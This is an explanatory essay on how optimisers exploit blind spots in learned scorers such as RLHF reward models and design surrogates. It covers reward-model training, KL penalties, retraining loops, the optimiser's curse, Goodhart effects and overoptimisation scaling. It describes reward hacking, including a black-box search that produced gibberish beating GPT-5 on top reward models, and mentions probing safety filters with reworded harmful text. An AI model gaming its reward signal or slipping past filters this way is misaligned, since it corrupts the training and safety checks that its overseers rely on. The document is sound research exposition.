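# How optimisers exploit learned scoring functions, and when retraining on their outputs helps

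## Learned scoring functions and the optimisers that use them

A learned scoring function, or scorer, is a model trained on judged examples to predict how good a new input is. The input might be a chatbot's answer, a candidate drug or the shape of a robot's leg. An optimiser is any process that searches for inputs with high scores. Using a scorer with an optimiser lets people search far more widely than if they had to judge every input themselves, and engineers do this routinely in both language model training and drug discovery. But a scorer is reliable only for inputs similar to its training examples, and an optimiser that searches hard for high scores tends to find inputs that the scorer overrates. The usual remedy is to judge what the optimiser found, add those judgements to the training data and retrain the scorer.

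Some notation helps. True quality, written $U(x)$, is what the scorer ought to predict for an input $x$: how useful an answer really is, or how strongly a molecule really inhibits a bacterium. The score is then

$$R(x) = U(x) + \text{error}(x).$$

An optimiser uses only the score, which is the sum of an input's quality and the scorer's error, so a point of error raises its result as much as a point of quality does. The training distribution is the population of inputs that the scorer's training examples came from.

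### Why people learn a scorer at all

Judging true quality is slow, and optimisers need many scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots using only people's preferences as a guide. Such programs practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, far more than people can supervise. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two video clips of a second or two each. So the researchers fitted a scorer to a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons per task and trained the programs on its scores.

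Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to large pretrained language models. One training run used two million scored texts. At four seconds each, a person would need about 2,200 hours to judge them, more than a year of full-time work, and checking a summary against its article takes much longer than watching a clip. The team collected 5,000 human comparisons for its simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, and used the scorer trained on them to judge the rest.

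In the laboratory, the ratio of candidates to measurements is even more lopsided. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for antibiotics among 46 billion molecules that chemists could assemble from purchasable parts. They tested 10,716 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, roughly one for every four million molecules in the search space. They trained a predictor of antibacterial activity on the results, used it to guide the search, and finally synthesised 79 molecules.

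### Reward models, surrogates and filters

Most of the evidence about what goes wrong comes from language models, where the scorer is called a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Engineers usually build one by taking a language model that already handles text well and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives examples ranging from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The optimiser's product is the language model being trained, which is called the policy. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. True quality here is how good a response is in the considered judgement of the people it should serve, which no instrument measures.

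Designers of molecules and machines call their scorer a surrogate model because it stands in for an experiment. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a collection of design test problems, points out that querying the true objective means physically building the candidate molecule, aircraft or robot and testing it. In one of its problems, sixty numbers describe the size, orientation and position of a simulated four-legged robot's limbs, and true quality is how fast the robot runs. A surrogate usually learns directly from measured values, and the standard training procedure minimises the average squared difference between prediction and measurement (reviewed in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Surrogates are easier to study than reward models in one respect, because anyone willing to build the design and test it can find out how wrong the score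 was.

A classifier that filters text is also a scorer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert notes that modern chat applications put safety filters such as WildGuard and LlamaGuard around the main model to intercept prompts and responses. Such a filter estimates the probability $p$ that a text is harmless, which can be converted into a score by taking the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A text with a 95% probability of being harmless scores $\ln 19$, or about 2.9, and one at 50% scores zero. Ziegler and colleagues used this conversion to turn a classifier of positive and negative product reviews into a reward for a language model. With a safety filter, though, the optimiser is often an outside person or program that tries one wording after another until a harmful text gets through. The filter's owner does not control that search and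 cannot keep it near familiar text.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

Surrogates can learn from measurements, but people are poor at giving a response a number. In early trials Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, and that comparisons were almost as useful. The usual raw material for a reward model is therefore a pair of responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$, with a record of which one the judge preferred. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects such choices to scores:

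$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(b)-R(a)\big)}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 1. Then $R(b)-R(a) = -1$, $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers $a$ is $1/1.37$, or 73%. The probability would be 50% if the scores were equal and 95% if $a$ scored three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the estimated chance that one player beats another depends on the difference between their ratings.

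Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the judges' choices probable under the formula. The loss for each pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks $a$ and 1.31 if the judge picks $b$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has magnitude $1-P$, which determines how strongly a comparison changes that gap. In the example, this magnitude is 0.27 if the judge picks $a$ and 0.73 if the judge picks $b$. It is close to zero whenever the model was already confident and right. In retraining, new comparisons therefore change a reward model most where it is confidently wrong.

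Only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities. Adding five points to every response's score changes none of them, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own until someone fixes a zero. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The equation $R = U + \text{error}$ likewise holds only if both quantities share a zero. The formula for the probabilities also implies that the judge almost never errs when the gap between scores is large, whereas real people misclick and lose concentration at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

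The loss is computed only on the pairs in the dataset, so the score is an extrapolation for responses unlike any in those pairs. A region where the extrapolation is far from true quality is a blind spot.

### How the optimiser searches

The simplest optimiser is best-of-$n$ sampling. A language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the scorer scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This process doesn't change the language model. Lambert explains that a close relative, rejection sampling, also trains the model on the highest-scoring responses.

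Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The RLHF Book, the online text of Lambert's textbook, introduces the idea with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded a reward more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on only when the room is cold. With a language model, each trial is a prompt and a complete response, and the reward is the scorer's number for the whole response. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a batch of responses, and the scorer scores them. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the altered policy writes the next batch.

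*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-n as a search very close to the starting model, since that model wrote every candidate. Reinforcement learning can move further from it because each step builds on the one before. After enough steps, the policy may be producing text that the starting model would almost never have written.

Gradient ascent on an input dispenses with the policy altogether. It holds the scorer fixed, takes an existing design $x_t$, and works out which small change to the design would raise the score fastest. It makes that change and repeats:

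$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x R(x_t),$$

where $\nabla_x R$ is the slope of the score with respect to each number in the design and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A laboratory test has no slope that anyone can read off, but a neural network does, which is a further reason to learn a scorer. For the robot, a step might lengthen the front legs a little and tilt the hind ones. Suppose that all the robots in the training data had legs between 10 and 20 centimetres long, and the longer-legged ones ran faster. The fitted slope will probably still point upwards at 20 centimetres, and the ascent will carry on to lengths that nobody ever tested. The method needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Words can't, and neither can molecules built from whole chemical parts, so Swanson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the parts.

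### The KL penalty

Developers of language models have a standard way to stop the policy from wandering too far. They subtract from each score a charge for departing from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{penalised}}(x) = R(x) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the policy in training gives response $x$ to the prompt, $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a response twenty times more probable, the logarithm of $\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$ is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Lambert reports that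 most RLHF implementations include a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

The same measure applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, where the KL divergence from the original output distribution is $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. This is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, and only 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs near those the reward model was trained on. The strength of these effects depends heavily on $\beta$. In theory, the policy that maximises the penalised score gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000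 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. This holds whether the extra point reflects quality or an error in the score.

The penalty constrains the policy but doesn't change the scorer. It also measures distance from the starting model, which is a fair substitute for distance from the scorer's training data only if the judged responses came from that model or a similar one. A strong penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. Trabucco and colleagues describe this trade-off in design problems. A search that moves away from the data reaches inputs that the surrogate wrongly scores highly, but a design better than every known one usually lies some way from the data too. Staying close to the data therefore gives up some improvement, while moving further away risks overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

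### The retraining loop

The alternative is to leave the search unrestricted, judge its outputs and retrain the scorer on them. Each round of this loop optimises against the current scorer, then submits a sample of the outputs to a judge, which may be a measurement, a person or a stronger model. The scorer is retrained on all the data collected so far, and the next round uses the new scorer. This approach dates back to the first modern reward models. Christiano and colleagues had the agent act, collected comparisons and refitted the reward model in parallel, as continuous processes. In their version with continuing data collection, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, while Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons to their labellers in large batches and retrained between batches. Design researchers call the loop online optimisation or active learning, and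 Kim and colleagues describe the setting in which no new measurements are possible as its zero-round version.

If the judge is accurate, each round of retraining adds correct labels in the region where the last search ended. But the next search uses the retrained scorer, and it may well end in a different region where nobody has judged any outputs. It is therefore unclear whether repeated retraining removes the scorer's errors or only moves them.

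## What a blind spot is, and why test accuracy does not show it

New judgements can correct some of a scorer's errors but not others, and the retraining loop is particularly suited to correcting blind spots. Let $P$ be the training distribution. A region $B$ of possible inputs is a blind spot if an input drawn from $P$ almost never falls in $B$ and the score $R$ is far from true quality $U$ for typical inputs in $B$. Only blind spots where the score is too high attract an optimiser, but where the score is too low, the optimiser can miss good inputs.

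Rarity is what keeps the error out of sight. The scorer's average error on familiar inputs is

$$P(B)\times(\text{average error in } B) + \big(1-P(B)\big)\times(\text{average error elsewhere}).$$

Suppose one response in 100,000 falls in $B$, and the scorer overrates those responses by 10 points. That adds 0.0001 points to its average error. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training pairs but are set aside before training. They count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the judge preferred. A held-out set of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 responses, and about 96% of such sets would include nothing from $B$. A single response from $B$ could change the measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. For the same reason, retraining can repair a blind spot while barely changing test accuracy.

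A blind spot can be close to the training data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on inputs that fool neural networks, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on a million points to tell which sphere a point lay on, and it made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet its learned boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Some points on the spheres were therefore on the wrong side of the boundary, even though they look just like the training data. Ten million correct answers are good evidence that the error rate is below about three in ten million, but they don't show that it is zero, and an optimiser may need only one misclassified point.

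### Other ways for a scorer to be wrong

Random label noise is the least harmful of the other faults. Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and one label in ten is flipped at random. The data will then show an 82% preference for $a$, and the reward model will learn a gap of 1.5 points between the two responses instead of 2.2. It will still rank $a$ above $b$, and more labels with the same noise will make that ranking more certain. This holds only if the flips are unrelated to the content of the responses. Flips that depend on the length of the responses do not average out, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which compares methods of training on preferences, tests them separately from random flips.

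If mislabelling systematically favours long responses, the scorer learns to reward length. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without making the input any better. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already thought cancerous, so the most accurate classifier for those images had to use it. Held-out images contain the same ink, so relying on it raises test accuracy too. More images from the same clinics would only strengthen this reliance, and correcting it requires images in which ink does not predict cancer. Harmless lesions with ink around them were presumably rare in the training set, so they may count as a blind spot too. But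 here the classifier learned the error from a pattern in the data, whereas in other blind spots the data do not determine the score.

A scorer may also lack the capacity to represent true quality. For example, a robot's speed might rise with leg length up to a point and then fall, while the surrogate can only fit a straight line. Testing more long-legged robots will tilt the line and worsen its predictions for short-legged ones. More data cannot fix this, though a larger model might. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on making reward models harder to exploit, lists too few parameters and too little data as separate weaknesses.

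It can be hard to tell which fault is responsible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes applying the same reinforcement learning recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses, while response lengths were much more stable with the largest. Length looks like a spurious feature here, but capacity also seems to matter, perhaps because length is easier for a small model to measure than substance. Capacity also limits how many blind spots a scorer can lose. In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Paul Christiano guessed that a network needs to be larger to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to get most of them right. If so, a scorer big enough for its training data may still be too small for a long series of retraining rounds.

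Finally, the judges may apply the wrong standard. If they can't check facts and prefer whichever answer sounds more confident, a scorer could agree with them on every input, and so pass every held-out test, but still be wrong about $U$. More labels from the same judges would reinforce the mistake, so correcting it requires different or better-equipped judges.

So the right data can in principle fix every problem here except a lack of capacity. Fixing a blind spot requires correct labels from inside the region.

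### Scorers that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

A rare region has almost no influence on training, so the data do little to determine the scores there. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification based on the number of ways to fit the same data that give different predictions elsewhere.

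The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations predict that the first disease will peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. The forecast depends on the arbitrary values from which the fitting started.

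Neural networks have far more freedom than this. The same researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ranking on the ordinary images did little to predict its ranking on the distorted ones. Ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease likewise varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from their training data. The defects differed from copy to copy, whereas a spurious feature would have given all the copies much the same defect.

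One of their theoretical results uses a simplified mathematical model of a very wide network, with a small shift in the inputs chosen specifically to increase one trained model's error. That error roughly tripled, while the error of a second model, trained on the same data with different random features, barely changed. An optimiser that works against one particular scorer chooses inputs in a similar way.

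Reward models behave similarly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The largest reward models, with three billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. But agreement between the reward models fell further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

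The disagreements can also be large. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same response, their scores had an average variance of more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead raises the chance that the judge prefers a response from 50% to 88%. The gaps between responses' scores also varied substantially from model to model, so the disagreement was not just a constant offset in each model's scores.

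The training method, and not only chance, can affect how a model scores cases its training data don't cover. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with those implied by direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate scorer. Each type was more accurate about half the time on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the ordinary models were more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implied models lost a further 3 points of accuracy on average and 7 at most.

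A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it is built on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "freedom". A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference to the pretrained models. In the follow-up's own training runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Gemma and Llama reward models close together, and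 the same amount did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

When two scorers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so training several copies of a scorer exposes some blind spots. It misses the ones that all the copies share. For example, all the reward models in one of Eisenstein and colleagues' groups gave a good score to the same long-winded reply that failed to answer the question.

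### What test accuracy does predict

Test accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 responses on other tasks. Picking from 16 responses is a gentle search. By the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, its KL divergence from the model that wrote the candidates is only 1.8 nats.

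The results differed when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. Reward models that suited the policy produced similarly good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest scorers produced little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. The experiment shows that a general accuracy score can miss the cause of such failures, but it doesn't prove that blind spots were responsible. *Nemotron-Cascade* similarly suggests that susceptibility to exploitation matters more than the last few points on the original RewardBench, where most good models already score above 90.

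Not every blind spot does damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that accuracy counts all wrong rankings alike, whatever their effect on training. They prove, for a simplified policy, that if the wrong scores fall only on responses the starting policy is very unlikely to give, training on the flawed scores produces nearly the same policy as training on the true ones. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the probability of those responses must be exponentially smaller. So a blind spot that is harmless in a short run may not be harmless in a long one.

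### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

Striking blind spots have been found in two reward models that rank high on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on the benchmark and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked sixth. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked them by training a language model with reinforcement learning to maximise the score, without access to the reward model's internals. Unlike a chatbot in ordinary training, the language model did not have to produce readable text. They then had it write eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared the scores with those of answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5.

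| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Mean score of random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Mean score of the responses found by the search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Share of those responses that beat GPT-5's answer | 98% | 98% |

The winning responses were meaningless strings of repeated fragments, mixing several languages with bits of computer code. On the Llama-based model, they scored 16 points higher than GPT-5's answers on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means odds of about nine million to one that a judge would prefer the gibberish. A variant of the search found different gibberish that also outscored GPT-5's answers to most prompts on the Qwen-based model.

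These results show that the top model on an accuracy benchmark can make enormous errors that the benchmark doesn't detect. They do not show that an ordinary policy would find the same errors, because the search was free to produce unreadable text. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training as a remedy, in which the scorer is trained on inputs found by searching for its mistakes, but they leave it to future work. Whether this would have removed these blind spots or just led the search to other gibberish is untested.

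### Hard cases for the definition

The random tokens in the same experiment are very unlike the training data, but they are not in a blind spot, because both reward models correctly scored them low. Distance from the training data makes a scoring error more likely but does not guarantee one. A blind spot can also include one strange-looking input and exclude another that looks just as strange. When Zhang and colleagues cut the winning gibberish to less than half its length, both models gave it low or negative scores. The Llama-based model's score was still only about 7 at seven-eighths of the full length, then jumped to more than 30.

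It is harder to tell whether a response is in a blind spot when it looks familiar but has one decisive flaw. The top model on RewardBench 2 chose correctly on 98% of the prompts where the wrong responses were off topic or unresponsive, but on only 66% of those where the wrong responses broke a precise instruction, such as to answer without the letter u. A response that breaks such an instruction may still be fluent, relevant and accurate, and resemble thousands of good ones in the training data. If such breaches were common in that data, the scorer is inaccurate and a held-out test will show it. If they were rare, the response is in a blind spot surrounded by familiar examples, like the misclassified points on the spheres.

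This case also shows why the definition has to be about regions of responses. Any single long response has a probability close to zero, so if rarity applied to single responses, every error on a long response would count as a blind spot. It is more useful to group responses by the property that determines their quality, which in this case is whether they breach an instruction. Someone who knows which property matters can write a test for it, as Malik and colleagues did, but an optimiser can find regions that nobody thought to describe.

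Competent judges disagree on some inputs, sometimes because several answers are equally good. RewardBench 2 includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", on which a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. Performance on these questions is unusually sensitive to arbitrary choices in training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which studies how to choose comparisons for labelling, reports that reward models trained with five different seeds varied by about 0.011 on the benchmark overall but by 0.072 on these questions. A scorer that prefers red to green by five points is plainly wrong, and this error is a blind spot if such questions were rare in its training data.

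In other cases the judges differ in their values, as they might over love and freedom. The error $R - U$ then has no definite size until the developers decide whose judgement $U$ represents, and labels cannot correct the score before that. If $U$ represents the average of an evenly split population, the two answers should score the same, and both of the reward models that Christian and colleagues compared may be in error, whereas one of the models may be right if $U$ represents a single group's view.

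## How optimisation turns rare scoring errors into typical outputs

A kind of response that the starting model writes once in 100,000 attempts matters little to anyone who samples from that model, but optimisation can make it most of the output. Since $R = U + \text{error}$, any rise in the average score is the sum of the changes in average quality and average error.

An idealised step of reinforcement learning shows how the rise divides between the two. Suppose that a small step of size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(\eta R)$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The averages change by

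$$\Delta\,\overline{U} = \eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Cov}(U,\text{error})\big], \qquad \Delta\,\overline{\text{error}} = \eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + \mathrm{Cov}(U,\text{error})\big],$$

where the variances and the covariance describe the policy's current outputs. If quality and error are unrelated, the covariance is zero and each part rises in proportion to its variance. An error that is the same for every response has no variance, so it does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. If the overrated responses tend to be bad ones, the covariance is negative, and average quality can fall while the score rises.

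### When half of a high score is error

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6. Its true quality is only about 2.3. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for normal distributions, which for averages of zero is

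$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid R = r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, half of any selected score is error. If the error had half the standard deviation of quality, its share would drop to 20%. Selecting with a perfect scorer would have yielded a response worth 3.24 from the same 1,000, so the errors lowered the selected response's quality by almost a full point. The search was still worthwhile, and a longer one would do better, because under these assumptions true quality never falls as the score rises.

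Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006). They considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54.

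The two-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) doesn't depend on normal distributions. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.22 in their 2006 paper, then corrected it to 0.54 a year later after finding a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the options share also reduce the disappointment, since they raise or lower every estimate together.

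Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior expectation, which here means halving every score. This makes the forecast accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same response is still chosen. The correction changes the choice only when someone knows that some scores are less reliable than others, and in a blind spot the scorer's output doesn't indicate that the score is unreliable.

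### When the highest scores come from bad inputs

The outcome is very different if large errors are rare and fall on bad inputs. Suppose the scorer is exact for 999 responses in 1,000, whose true quality again has a standard normal distribution. The remaining one in 1,000 has a true quality of −1 and an error of +10, so it scores 9. This blind spot adds only 0.01 points to the scorer's average error. But ordinary responses practically never score 9, so best-of-$n$ sampling picks a response from the blind spot whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

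| $n$ | Chance that the winner is from the blind spot | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.0 | −1.0 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks near $n = 100$ and then falls sharply. Someone watching only the score would think the search kept improving.

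Reinforcement learning makes a rare scoring error typical by compounding its effect over many steps. Suppose the idealised steps continue until each response's original probability has been multiplied by $\exp(\lambda R)$, before rescaling. The blind spot then supplies 0.9% of the output at $\lambda = 0.25$, 7% at 0.5, 39% at 0.75 and 83% at 1. Average true quality peaks at about 0.4 near $\lambda = 0.5$ and falls to −0.7 at $\lambda = 1$. The collapse is rapid because the variance of the error grows as the policy visits the blind spot more often, which makes the next step push the policy there more strongly. That variance rises from 0.1 at the start to nearly 7 at $\lambda = 0.5$, while the variance of quality stays close to 1.

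In a real policy, this feedback loop extends beyond the original blind spot. Training on one response changes parameters that also affect similar responses, so the next batch includes some that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The scorer has even less data on these, and if it overrates some of them by more than it overrated the original response, later training steps move the policy towards them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the same loop, in which the policy drifts to where the reward model is less reliable and optimisation then amplifies the model's error.

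The size of an error also matters more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$ sampling. If the error in the example were +6 instead of +10, the bad responses would score 5 and still outscore nearly all the ordinary ones. The table's middle column would be lower, but its other columns would hardly change. But in the idealised reinforcement learning run, the blind spot's share at $\lambda = 1$ would drop from 83% to 8%.

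### Two kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, two of which correspond to the examples above.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the winner is worse than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the foundations of rational agency, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

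In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches inputs where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The scorer may be too simple, like the surrogate that could only fit a straight line to the robots' speeds, or the relationship itself may change at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read systematically low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

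The distinction matters for retraining, which can correct a bad extrapolation but will leave some regressional effect as long as the scorer is imperfect.

### Measuring the rise and fall

These examples assume a particular distribution of errors. Studying what real reward models do requires knowing the true quality of very many optimised responses, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model of six billion parameters, called a gold scorer, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised against each small scorer, using best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and graded the results with the gold scorer.

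At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the small scorer's own score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and setting that policy's gold score to zero, the researchers found that two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

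The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have separate values for each method. $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$ governs how quickly the gain wears off. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the height of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

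Gao and colleagues attribute the $\alpha$ term partly to regressional Goodhart and the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart. This is because independent, normally distributed errors can make the gold score rise more slowly than the small scorer's score, as in the first worked example, but they can't make it fall.

Larger scorers were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted scorers of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. Increasing scorer size therefore had little effect on the early gain but postponed the decline in gold score. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain, since the larger policy started out better, but barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

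More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, scorers of every size did little better than chance. The researchers found no formula for the effect of data as simple as the one for scorer size. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for random guessing. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

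The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are far more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a scorer with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it ranked a tornado full of sharp debris highest, scoring it well above the sponge, while the gold scorer scored it well below. Among 30,000, the small scorer's top answer was a pothole, which the gold scorer scored slightly above the sponge.

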